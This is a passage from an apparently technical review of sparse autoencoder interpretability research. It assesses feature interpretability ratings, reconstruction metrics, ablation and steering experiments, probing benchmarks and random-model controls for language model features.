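For each feature or neuron, the researchers divided the activations into 11 evenly spaced ranges between zero and the maximum. Jermyn looked at examples from every range, and at the tokens that the unit promoted, and tried to form a single interpretation. He then gave up to 3 points for his confidence in the interpretation, 5 for how well the activating tokens in a range fitted it, 3 for how well the promoted tokens fitted it and 3 for how specific it was. The researchers considered a score above 8 out of 14 quite interpretable.

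The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that Jermyn couldn't form any hypothesis about what the neuron represented. A gap this large is unlikely to be noise in the ratings, and using the whole activation range makes it more convincing. Features did worse at lower activations, where they matched the interpretation less consistently. The researchers thought this might mean that some learned directions were slightly inaccurate.

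There was only one rater, so nobody knows how closely a second would have agreed. That rater, Jermyn, was a core contributor to the project and had helped write the scoring rules. The blinding was also probably imperfect. In random text, the average feature was at zero on 88% of tokens, compared with 54% for the average neuron, so someone who had spent months looking at both could often have guessed which was which.

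The sample also left out 460 of the 4,096 features, which either never fired or fired on less than one token in a million. Including them would lower the average, though the remaining 3,636 still outnumber the layer's 512 neurons by about seven to one. The researchers published all the features and neurons online so that readers could check a random sample. Nanda's independent replication, on a different one-layer model, also found that a significant fraction of the features were interpretable.

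### Predicting the promoted tokens

Claude's predictions of the activations were also more accurate for features than for neurons. When Claude used the explanations to tell promoted tokens from random ones, it was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

The median neuron did even worse, at 53%. The average was probably higher because a minority of neurons were fairly easy to explain. For features, the median was the same as the average.

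This test is not quite independent of the explanations. When Claude wrote each explanation, it saw the activating text and the ten tokens that the feature promoted most, and the test used roughly the next fifty. A good score could therefore mean that the activating text predicts the feature's effect, or just that the promoted tokens resemble each other. Claude saw the same kind of information for neurons, however, so this doesn't explain the gap between features and neurons.

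### Are the learned features just the best neurons?

Learned features could also be easier to explain than the average neuron if the autoencoder simply picked out the few neurons that were already easy to explain. Bricken and colleagues checked this for the features they studied closely. Their feature for Arabic script drew on many neurons, 27 of them with a weight of at least 0.1. The neuron with the most similar activations responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic was only a small part of that mixture. Among the 20 strongest examples for each neuron in the layer, the researchers found just one in Arabic. The base64 and Hebrew features had correlations of only 0.18 and 0.10 with their most similar neurons.

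Nanda measured how many neurons it took to describe each feature in a whole dictionary. About 4% of the features were well described by a single neuron and another 4% by 2 to 10 neurons. The other 92% were spread over many neurons, so most features did not simply duplicate individual neurons.

Even so, individual neurons may be more useful than these comparisons suggest. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units in Llama 3.1 8B that could account for its choice between singular and plural verbs. About 200 neurons were enough, which is roughly the number of learned features needed. Neurons looked worse in earlier work partly because it used the output of the MLP block, which mixes the neurons together, instead of the neurons' own activations. Using that output required about 100 times as many units.

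Bricken and colleagues already used the neurons' own activations in 2023, so this criticism doesn't apply to their comparison. The result also concerns how many neurons a task needs, not how easy they are to explain. In a separate example about state capitals, Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. So a small set of neurons can matter for a task even if the typical neuron is hard to describe.

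## How much of the model's behaviour did the reconstructions keep?

A dictionary of easily explained features could still miss most of what a layer does. To measure this, researchers run the language model on ordinary text, replace one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and run the later layers on the result. If the model still predicts the next token about as well as before, the reconstruction has kept most of the information those layers use.

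### Three measures

Papers report the damage in three ways, and a dictionary can look good on one and poor on another.

- Unexplained variance compares the activations with their reconstructions, without running the rest of the model. It is the average squared error divided by the activations' average squared distance from their mean. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and always guessing the mean scores 1.
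- The rise in loss is the increase in the language model's own prediction loss, in nats per token (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Some papers give the perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 25 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 25 equally likely tokens.
- Loss recovered compares this rise with the damage from setting the layer's activations to zero:

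$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\text{loss with layer zeroed} - \text{loss with reconstruction}}{\text{loss with layer zeroed} - \text{original loss}}$$

Suppose the original loss is 3.0, zeroing the layer raises it to 4.0, and the reconstruction gives 3.2. The loss recovered is (4.0 − 3.2)/(4.0 − 3.0), or 80%.

### The 2023 figures

When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction, the model's perplexity on the Pile rose from 25 to 40. This is an increase in loss of ln(40/25), or about 0.47 nats per token.

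Bricken and colleagues recovered 79% of the loss with the 4,096-feature dictionary they studied most closely. They recovered 94.5% with 131,072 features and the same L1 coefficient, so the improvement came from the larger dictionary. The blinded rater scored features from only the smaller dictionary, so the best evidence that the features are interpretable applies to the dictionary that recovered 79%.

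Nanda's replication on another one-layer model scored 92%, and still scored 91% without the very rare features that made up about 60% of his dictionary. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how many of a dictionary's features are useful.

### Zeroing a layer is a lenient reference point

Loss recovered depends heavily on how much the loss rises when the activations are set to zero. An MLP layer only adds to the residual stream, so when its activations are zeroed, the rest of the stream still reaches the later layers. Zeroing the residual stream removes everything the model has computed so far, including the identity of the current token.

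*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) is the conference version of the paper that measured shrinkage. It reports that at layer 12 of Pythia-2.8B, zeroing the MLP output raised the loss from 1.97 to 2.02, while zeroing the residual stream raised it to 10.66.

If a reconstruction raised the loss by 0.01 nats, the loss recovered would be about 79% for the MLP and 99.9% for the residual stream, although the model would be equally impaired in both cases. Loss recovered may not be comparable even between two MLP layers in the same model. In Google's Gemma-7B, zeroing the MLP output raised the loss by 0.05 nats at layer 13 and by 23.6 nats at layer 27.

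The September result would look much better as a percentage of loss recovered. If zeroing layer 2 of Pythia-70M also raised the loss to about 10.7, an increase of 0.47 nats would count as 94% recovered. That would be about the same as Anthropic's best figure, even though perplexity rose by 60%.

Zero is also an unusual value for a layer's activations to take. Anthropic's autoencoder adds a learned constant vector to every reconstruction, so it could get a positive score even with all its features switched off. Suppose that replacing every activation with the layer's average gives a loss of 3.5 in the first example. With that loss as the baseline, the loss recovered is (3.5 − 3.2)/(3.5 − 3.0), or 60% instead of 80%.

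Rajamanoharan and colleagues consider the average a better-justified reference point. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses it, on the grounds that zeroing the residual stream pushes a model into states that don't occur in normal use and so exaggerates the layer's importance. Zeroing the residual stream at layer 28 of Pythia-2.8B gave a loss of 27.9, far worse than the loss of about 10.8 from assigning equal probability to all of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens.

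Using a different reference point doesn't change the ranking of autoencoders trained on the same layer. Anthropic's larger dictionary would still score higher than its smaller one, but both percentages could be lower.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* shows that this measure can make a reconstruction look better than it is. OpenAI's researchers trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, and it recovered 98.2% of the loss. But GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place had a loss that a language model trained from scratch could reach with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

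Expressing a small rise in loss as the equivalent drop in training compute can make it look dramatic, because the last improvements in a model's loss require by far the most compute. But those improvements are also part of what separates a strong model from a weaker one, and they may depend on the features that researchers most want to find.

### Why low error and preserved behaviour can come apart

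Unexplained variance doesn't require choosing a reference layer, but it counts all errors of the same size as equally bad, even though many errors in an MLP layer have no effect on the model's output. Nanda pointed out that his model's 2,048 neurons feed into a residual stream with only 512 dimensions, so three-quarters of the dimensions of the MLP activations can't affect the output. The same is true of Anthropic's model, which has 512 neurons and a 128-dimensional residual stream. An autoencoder trained on these activations uses some of its features to reconstruct parts of the activations that the model never uses.

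*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a similar case. Braun and colleagues had found that the direction with the most variance at one site had no effect on the model's behaviour after the first token. An ordinary autoencoder still used 593 features to represent that direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output used two.

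A component that holds little of the variance can also have a large effect on the model's output. In another experiment in the survey, researchers split the vectors for various concepts into a small component, chosen for its influence on the output, and a remainder. The small component held only about 6–7% of the variance. When they swapped it for the same component of a second concept, that concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder had this effect in 5% of trials.

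A few very large activations can make the explained-variance figure almost meaningless. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction held 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models they studied. Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. The variance outside it was only about 0.11% of the total, so missing a third of it lowered the overall figure by only about 0.04 percentage points.

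This is a reason to be careful with variance figures for the residual stream, including those from 2023. The rise in the model's loss is a better guide to its behaviour. Cunningham and colleagues suggested training autoencoders to minimise the change in the model's output directly, and Braun and colleagues later did so.

### Sparsity against accuracy

A reconstruction score also means little without the number of active features, because researchers can improve it just by weakening the sparsity penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that the loss recovered approached 100% as more features fired. They therefore compared autoencoders by plotting the whole curve of accuracy against L0, the average number of active features.

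Cunningham and colleagues took the smoothness of their curves, which had no sharp bend, as some evidence against a single correct decomposition. Suppose every activation were the sum of exactly 20 equally strong features. An autoencoder with the right directions would need 20 active units. Allowing only 10 would lose about half of the activation's squared size, and allowing 30 would hardly help, so the curve would bend sharply at 20.

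However, a single correct decomposition can also give a smooth curve if the features vary in strength. Suppose the features don't overlap and their strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With an L1 coefficient of α, the penalty lowers each strength by t = α/2 and switches off any feature weaker than t. A fraction t of the active features goes silent, and the share of the squared size lost is

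$$3t^2 - 2t^3$$

At t = 0.2, a fifth of the features are off and about 10% is lost. At t = 0.5, half are off and 50% is lost. The curve has no knee between these points, even though the dictionary is exactly right. The strengths of real features probably vary at least this much, so the lack of a knee is weak evidence that a dictionary is wrong.

### How much of the error was shrinkage?

The L1 penalty makes active features too weak, an effect called shrinkage, so some of the 2023 error could have come from good directions with the wrong strengths. Later designs let us estimate how much. In a gated autoencoder, one part of the encoder decides which features are active and another sets their strengths, and the penalty applies only to the first. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that this design removed shrinkage and needed about half as many active features as an ordinary autoencoder for similar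 accuracy. In a largely blinded comparison, raters found the gated features about as interpretable as ordinary ones.

DeepMind's researchers then tested whether correcting shrinkage was enough to explain the gated autoencoder's improvement. They took an ordinary L1 autoencoder for the MLP activations of a one-layer model, kept its directions fixed, and learned only a new scale and offset for each feature. This corrected the shrinkage but produced only a small part of the improvement. Similarly, OpenAI's researchers re-fitted the strengths of an L1 autoencoder's active features and closed only part of the gap with TopK autoencoders.

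The one-layer experiment is close to Anthropic's set-up, so the 2023 dictionaries probably had the same problem. Correcting the strengths of their features would have helped somewhat, but much of the remaining error must have come from the features' directions or from the wrong features switching on.

### The long tail and the unexplained remainder

Bricken and colleagues said readers should take their percentages with "a significant grain of salt". They worried mainly that there was a long tail of features, so that each further gain in loss recovered would take more features than the last.

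Towards Monosemanticity reported that going from 4,096 to 131,072 features, or five doublings, cut the unrecovered share from 21% to 5.5%. On average, each doubling removed about a quarter of what was left. A rough extrapolation suggests that reaching 99% recovery would take more than 10 million features for a layer with 512 neurons.

Rare features also have little effect on an average over all tokens. Suppose a feature fires on one token in a million and lowers the loss by 5 nats each time. Losing it would raise the average loss by 0.000005 nats, and losing 10,000 such features would raise it by 0.05 nats. A dictionary could therefore get a high score while missing thousands of features that greatly improve predictions when they are active.

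Larger dictionaries may never capture everything in the activations. OpenAI's researchers found that a formula for the error fitted much better if it included a constant, an amount of error that remains however large the dictionary is. They suggested this might be because activations contain something like unstructured noise, which a sparse dictionary can hardly compress.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this remainder in Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active features per token, Shi and colleagues give their fitted formula for the unexplained variance as

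$$0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$$

where n is the number of features in the dictionary. This works out at about 31% for 16,000 features and 22% for a million. The formula never falls below 18.6%, though Shi and colleagues caution that this is an extrapolation and not a proven limit.

Engels and colleagues then used a linear map to predict the error from the original activation. They could predict between 15% and 72% of it, depending on the autoencoder. The predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, so they think it includes features the autoencoder hasn't learned yet. In the middle layers, the part the map couldn't predict stayed roughly constant at a given sparsity.

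The researchers trained new autoencoders on the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error to see whether the two differed in kind. The autoencoders left 59% of the variance unexplained in the unpredictable part and 54% in the predictable part, and the features from the unpredictable part were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, but they fit the idea that some of the error is something other than missing features. Both parts raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so neither is harmless noise.

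Autoencoder errors also caused some concern because they seemed unusually harmful. According to Engels and colleagues, Gurnee found that these errors raised the model's loss more than random changes of the same size. The difference disappeared in later studies that used more realistic random changes, which pointed from one real activation towards another.

Newer methods have reduced what the reconstructions lose but have not eliminated it. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the activations, trained the autoencoder on the rest, and added the direction back afterwards. In models where one direction dominates, this reduced the damage to predictions by up to 44%. Before this change, their autoencoders left 12–33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. The change reduced the error there by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in the other models they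 tested.

Researchers who trace a model's computations through learned features often add back what the reconstruction misses as a separate error term. This keeps the model's output the same, but part of the computation then passes through a term that nobody has explained. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the error term accounted for 6% of the variance at layer 0 and 53% at layer 22 on the prompts studied.

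### What a good reconstruction can establish

The rise in perplexity from 25 to 40 shows that the September dictionary for layer 2 had lost something the model uses. Reconstruction tests can give good evidence that a dictionary is incomplete, but much weaker evidence that its features are the right ones.

OpenAI's researchers describe an extreme case in which an autoencoder has unlimited features and assigns a separate one to every possible activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature per token, but would reveal nothing about the model's structure.

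Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders whose decoder directions were nearly random by substituting their reconstructions into the language model. These autoencoders preserved the model's predictions about as well as fully trained L1 autoencoders, and sometimes better. Autoencoders with either the decoder or the encoder completely frozen at random values did only modestly worse.

Anthropic's 79% figure supports the claim that the dictionary keeps most of what the MLP layer contributes to average prediction, at least compared with setting the layer's output to zero. It doesn't measure how much of the layer people understand. Bricken and colleagues noted that some features had no clear interpretation and that others might still be polysemantic when weakly active.

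They suggested a stricter test in which the model would run on activations predicted from the features' written explanations, as Bills and colleagues had done for single neurons. They estimated that using a large language model to make the predictions would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for 100,000 features on a single passage of 4,096 tokens.

OpenAI's researchers later ran a version that needed less compute on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using simple token patterns as explanations. In the best case, the resulting model predicted text better than one that uses only the previous token. The explanations still missed most of what the autoencoder had reconstructed, though more expressive ones might have captured more.

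## Did changing a feature change the output as expected?

Researchers test what a single feature does by changing its activation while the model runs and looking at the output. They can ablate the feature (remove its contribution), pin it at a high value, or patch it (give it the activation it had on a different text). A good reconstruction can't replace these tests, because it shows only that the dictionary as a whole keeps most of what a layer contributes.

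Bricken and colleagues treated a feature's effects on the model's output as a separate check, because the autoencoder's training doesn't use them. If a feature fires on Arabic text and also makes the model predict Arabic characters, the autoencoder wasn't trained to produce the second result.

### Swapping a name

Cunningham and colleagues tested their dictionaries on indirect object identification, a simple task others had already studied. The model has to complete sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the answer is "Bob". For each sentence, the group made a target version with one name changed, such as "Vanessa" instead of "Bob". They then measured how many features they had to change before the model's output for the original sentence resembled its output for the target.

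1. Run the model on the target sentence. Save its output and the activation $\bar{c}_{i,j}$ of every feature $j$ at every token $i$.
2. Run the model on the original sentence up to the same layer, and compute its feature activations $c_{i,j}$.
3. Choose a set of features $F$ and replace each residual stream vector $x_i$ with

$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar{c}_{i,j} - c_{i,j})\, f_j$$

4. Run the remaining layers and compare the output with the target output.

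For the last step, the group used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they become more different. If the model gives Vanessa 90% and Bob 10% on the target sentence, and the patched model gives each 50%, the divergence is about 0.51.

To decide which features to patch first, the group used ACDC, an algorithm for finding the parts of a model that matter for a task. It averaged over 50 examples to produce an order in which each further patch usually brought the output closer to the target. The group ran it separately on each dictionary and on the principal components.

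At layer 11 of the 24-layer Pythia-410M, the sparse dictionaries reached a given divergence with fewer patches than PCA and smaller changes to the activations. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty didn't have this advantage, so the advantage seems to depend on the penalty and not just on using an autoencoder. The dictionaries were trained on about 7 million activations from general text, with no emphasis on this task.

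Dictionaries with a larger penalty never got as close to the target, however many features the group patched. This is because, when $F$ contains every feature, the patched vector is the reconstruction of the target activation plus the part of the original activation that the dictionary failed to reconstruct. Any information about "Bob" in that part stays in place. A full set of principal components reconstructs activations exactly, so patching all of them would reproduce the target output, although the sparse dictionaries work better when only a few features are patched.

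PCA is also a fairly weak baseline. The group didn't patch individual residual stream dimensions, random directions, ICA components or supervised directions, which researchers find using labelled examples. For example, someone who knows that the names matter could subtract the average activation for "Bob" sentences from the average for "Vanessa" sentences and patch along that direction. The experiment shows that sparse features isolate this behaviour better than principal components do, but not that they are the best way to isolate it.

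### Apostrophes, parentheses and Arabic script

Cunningham and colleagues also tested the effects of single features. They ablated their apostrophe feature by lowering the activation along its direction only until the feature switched off. The prediction that fell the most was "s", the token that follows the apostrophe in words like "let's". Around 12,000 tokens became at least slightly less likely, but the group plotted only the larger drops.

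The researchers found this feature by giving the model a text ending in "Dave'" and checking which features fired most on the final apostrophe. The strongest responded mainly to a single unusual dimension of the residual stream, and the second responded to the apostrophe in names like "O'Brien". They presented the third. Other features responded to the apostrophes in "I'll" and "don't".

Another case study traced the last-layer feature for closing parentheses back through Pythia-70M. The group took 20 contexts in which the feature's activation was at least half its maximum, ablated each feature of the previous layer in turn, and ranked those features by how much ablating them weakened the parenthesis feature. Repeating this for the highest-ranked features gave a tree that reached back through the earlier layers. Many features in the tree represented similar things in successive layers and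 pointed in similar directions.

Ablating one feature at a time can miss causes. If either of two features is enough to activate a third, removing just one will have little effect on it. The group also looked for connections using the weights alone, by passing a layer 4 feature through the next MLP and comparing the result with layer 5 features, but found no meaningful connections.

Bricken and colleagues reported that Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic feature fires. The share was 25% when the feature was barely active and 98% at activations above 5. In a random sample, the feature failed to fire on five examples of the Arabic prefix "al-" (roughly "the"), but another Arabic feature fired on exactly those.

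They tested its effect on the output in three ways:

- They multiplied the feature's direction by the weights between the MLP and the output, which gives the approximate effect on every possible next token. The tokens it promoted most were Arabic characters and pieces of them.
- They ablated the feature on real text. In one short Arabic passage, this made every token in Arabic script harder to predict and the full stop easier.
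- They gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, pinned the feature at its highest observed value and let the model continue. The text it produced matched their interpretation of the feature.

The second and third tests matter because the first can overstate an effect. A feature might promote Arabic tokens too weakly to noticeably change the output, or fire only where other features make those tokens very unlikely.

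The DNA feature fired on the characters 5'-, which aren't part of a DNA sequence but often come just before one. Ablating the feature there made the model worse at predicting the sequence that followed.

These cherry-picked features were easy to analyse because a simple program can recognise Arabic script or DNA, but not text about fantasy games. Bricken and colleagues published ablations for every feature in the dictionary so that readers could look beyond these examples.

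### A sensible effect doesn't require an exact direction

These experiments are good evidence that the model uses something along the learned directions, but weaker evidence that the directions are exactly right. Suppose the model has a true Arabic direction, and the learned one has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with it. Subtracting one unit of the learned direction removes 0.8 units along the true direction and 0.6 units along a perpendicular one. The predicted probability of Arabic text would still fall, as expected.

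Korznikov and colleagues found a similar problem with a benchmark that measures how precisely features can be used to edit a model. Their partly random dictionaries scored 0.73 and fully trained ones scored 0.72, so a good score on this benchmark doesn't show that training found the right directions.

### Steering against simpler methods

Both 2023 teams hoped that learned features would eventually be useful. Cunningham and colleagues mentioned steering, which means pushing a model's output towards a chosen concept, and Bricken and colleagues also suggested monitoring a model for particular features.

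In 2024, Conmy and Nanda at Google DeepMind reported mixed results from an early test of steering with learned features in GPT-2 XL. They compared the features with existing steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A single feature for anger was clearly better than the existing anger vector, but for weddings, the autoencoder's reconstruction of the existing vector was slightly worse than the original.

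In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison on two Gemma 2 models. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the published labels of learned features. For the methods that need training examples, a language model wrote 144 per concept, half with the concept and half without. To test steering, they gave the Gemma models ordinary instructions and had another language model rate each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

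The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating lowers it sharply. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, while 2, 2 and 0 give zero. A method therefore can't score well by making the model repeat one word.

For detection, each method had to recognise text containing the concept. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over the four layers.

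| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both tasks) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Learned feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Learned feature, chosen with the training examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
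| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | Not tested | 0.914 |

Steering with learned features worked far worse than prompting. It also worked modestly worse than steering with the difference between two average activations, which did better on 59% of concepts, counting each tie as half a win.

The detection results suggest that poor labels were a large part of the problem. Using the training examples instead of the label to choose the feature raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, though counting words did about as well, so this wasn't a hard test. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the poor performance was at least partly due to the automated labels, which tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. A wrong label lowers the score of a feature chosen by its label, but doesn't affect a method trained on examples of the labelled concept.

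Better detection didn't improve steering. The linear probe, a classifier trained on the activations, was one of the best detectors but steered even worse than the learned features.

### Choosing features by their effects

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that researchers had been steering with the wrong features. They distinguished input features, which mainly reflect the text given to the model, from output features, which mainly affect the text it generates next. In Gemma 2, early layers had mostly input features, late layers had mostly output features, and few features scored highly as both.

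One layer 8 feature fired on the word "primary". Amplifying it did nothing at first, then made the model repeat "school". A layer 22 feature for hair could steer the model to write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 2023 case studies, in which the activating text and the effect fitted together. Arad and colleagues' input score measures whether a feature fires on the same tokens that it promotes. The apostrophe feature would score poorly because it fires on apostrophes and promotes "s", even though this behaviour makes sense. A low input score therefore doesn't mean that the activating text is a bad guide to the effect. The one-layer model was also an easy case, since its features affect the output directly rather than through later layers.

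To find output features, Arad and colleagues amplified each feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how likely the model became to produce the tokens that feature should promote. They then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B, using only features that passed a threshold. Filtering the features this way raised the average score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. LoRA had scored about 0.6 at these layers and prompting about 1.07.

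They described the improvement over AxBench as two- to threefold, but not all of it came from the filter. Their unfiltered features already scored well above the 0.191 and 0.140 that AxBench had reported for the same layers. The filter also removes concepts whose features steer badly, while the LoRA and prompting scores cover all the concepts. The filter is useful for finding features that work, but it may remove the feature for a particular concept that someone needs.

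In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) improved the labels instead. They ran Gemma 2 9B on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums and matched each feature with the tags, such as "baseball", that users had given the posts on which it fired. After some filtering, they kept the 50 best matches per forum and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several forums, these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. A random sample of features with the old labels did about as badly as Wu and colleagues had reported.

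Jørgensen and Hansen's method worked almost as well when they dropped the filter for effects on the output and chose features only by which posts activated them. This is better evidence for the 2023 claim than the hand-picked cases. For well-matched features, the text that activates a feature seems to predict the effect of changing it. This may not hold for a typical feature, because they selected the best matches from dictionaries of about 131,000 features.

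Prompting still steered the model better than changing its features did. Jørgensen and Hansen considered this comparison a little unfair because the model had been trained to follow instructions. But they also described feature steering as "controlled damage" and thought it was less useful in production than in research, where it can be used to confirm what a feature represents.

Another problem is that a concept may be split among several features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that steering with the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour doesn't work best. Features that point in a similar direction to a linear probe for the behaviour tend to work about as well, so adding them can help.

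### Do learned features make better detectors?

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used 113 datasets to test how well learned features detect properties of text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they picked the features, usually 16 or 128, whose average activations differed most between the two classes, and trained a simple classifier on them. The competing methods used the model's activations directly.

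One study tested whether adding learned features would help someone who already had the standard methods. For each dataset, it chose the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data, once with learned features among the options and once without. This avoids giving learned features credit for a lucky result on the test data. With plenty of balanced data, learned features were chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance was slightly lower than when they weren't an option.

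The researchers expected learned features to help more under difficult conditions, because a few meaningful features should overfit less than thousands of raw numbers. They tried as few as two training examples, very unequal classes, up to half the labels flipped at random, and test data that differed from the training data. Learned features gave no overall advantage in any of these conditions.

A feature for "living room" failed when the researchers translated the text into French. It detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC in French was only 0.64 because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. "Mentions of living rooms" was a good description of the English examples, but the feature didn't represent the concept across languages.

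Kantamneni and colleagues also showed how much a weak baseline can affect the results. Learned features beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token. This rose to 19.6% when the features could use every token but the baselines couldn't, and fell to 8.7% when the baselines included one that also used every token.

Better autoencoders don't seem to have changed the results much. The researchers compared eight designs, from the ReLU autoencoder of October 2023 to one from December 2024, and found a slight improvement that wasn't statistically significant. The choice of design therefore probably doesn't explain the negative results.

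Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got similar results in 2025 on a task closer to practical use, detecting harmful requests. They trained classifiers on some kinds of jailbreak (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) and tested them on others. A linear probe was nearly perfect, with an AUROC above 0.999 even on kinds of jailbreak it hadn't been trained on. Single learned features couldn't fit the training data well. Combinations of about 20 could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks, the opposite of what the team had expected.

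The reconstructions lacked some of the necessary information. A linear probe trained on them instead of the original activations lost only about 0.002 AUROC on familiar data but 0.048 on the new data. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe.

The DeepMind team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, citing its own results, AxBench, and the work of Kantamneni and colleagues. It no longer expected the method to transform interpretability, though it didn't consider it useless. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the researchers behind the 113-dataset study, likewise calls further work on more ambitious versions reasonable, though not because the current ones are great.

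Losing to a linear probe doesn't make a learned feature meaningless, because the probe needs labelled examples of the concept and an autoencoder gets none. Kantamneni and colleagues noted that even a model's true features might give only a small advantage in these tests. Smith and colleagues pointed out that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. I think these results should change our view of the 2023 work mainly by weakening the hope that interpretable features would also be the best tools for control and detection. They count less against the claim that the model uses the features, which the ablations test more directly.

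### Where learned features have helped

Learned features have been more useful for finding things that researchers weren't looking for. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmless from harmful requests seemed to respond to question marks. They found that only the harmless set contained questions, and fixed the data before training their linear probe. The autoencoder therefore contributed to the probe's near-perfect score.

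Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that fired on ungrammatical sentences and often did not match the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, and by their vote 25% of the labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature was considerably more accurate than an ordinary classifier trained on the faulty labels. But the ordinary classifier could also have revealed the problem, because most of the sentences where its output did not match the label really were ungrammatical.

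Learned features also beat the alternatives on a few tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues cite an experiment in which, when labelled data was scarce, ablating these features was the best way to stop a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text searches). Smith and colleagues thought most such successes were in somewhat niche or contrived settings.

The more recent *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares learned features with ordinary activation vectors for matching items across formal languages. Between Lean 4 and other languages for computer-checked proofs, learned features improved the matching score by 0.03 for Isabelle, 0.14 for Metamath and 0.30 for HOL Light. They also beat a text-based baseline by at least 0.15 each time. For seven programming languages, the features scored from 0.06 worse than the activation vectors to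 0.01 better, and the text baseline beat the features every time.

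## Did the features reflect the model or only the text it read?

An autoencoder learns from activations, which depend on both the text and what the model has learned. Text has structure of its own, and some of it remains even in the activations of an untrained network.

Suppose a network assigns a random vector to every token in its vocabulary and is never trained. The vector for "Stark" is meaningless, but it is the same each time the token appears. An autoencoder could learn a feature for that vector, and the feature would fire only on "Stark". It would be monosemantic and easy to explain but reveal nothing about how a language model works.

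Apollo Research's *activation space interpretability may be doomed* draws a general distinction between features of the activations, which help describe the activations' statistical structure, and features of the model, which the model's own computations use. In one commenter's example, the data lie along a complicated curve in a plane, and a layer only rotates the plane. A dictionary trained on the layer's output would split the curve into distinct features, although the layer treats every point the same way.

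Researchers have used three kinds of random control, which test different things:

- Random directions in a trained model show how readable an arbitrary direction is. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which the strongest examples for random directions formed coherent patterns about as often as those for neurons.
- A dictionary trained on a randomised model shows whether readable features require a model that has learned anything.
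- A partly random dictionary on a trained model shows whether good scores require learned directions.

Only the randomised model directly tests whether the features could come from the text alone.

### Anthropic's shuffled model

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues ran this control by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model and training a new dictionary on the shuffled model's activations. Shuffling kept the individual weights but destroyed their arrangement. Many of the new features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of text such as code or LaTeX, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of them. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone does.

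In the main text, the comparison rests on inspection, and readers are invited to look at the features themselves. The automated interpretability scores, reported in an appendix, are less reassuring because the shuffled model's features had a higher median score than the trained model's.

Single-token features explain this result. The researchers counted a feature as single-token if the same token had the largest activation in all 20 examples from the feature's strongest activation range. The shuffled model had more of these features, and they fired more consistently on the same token even when only weakly active, which made their activations trivial to predict. Among the other features, the trained model's scored higher than the shuffled model's, which scored about as badly as polysemantic neurons.

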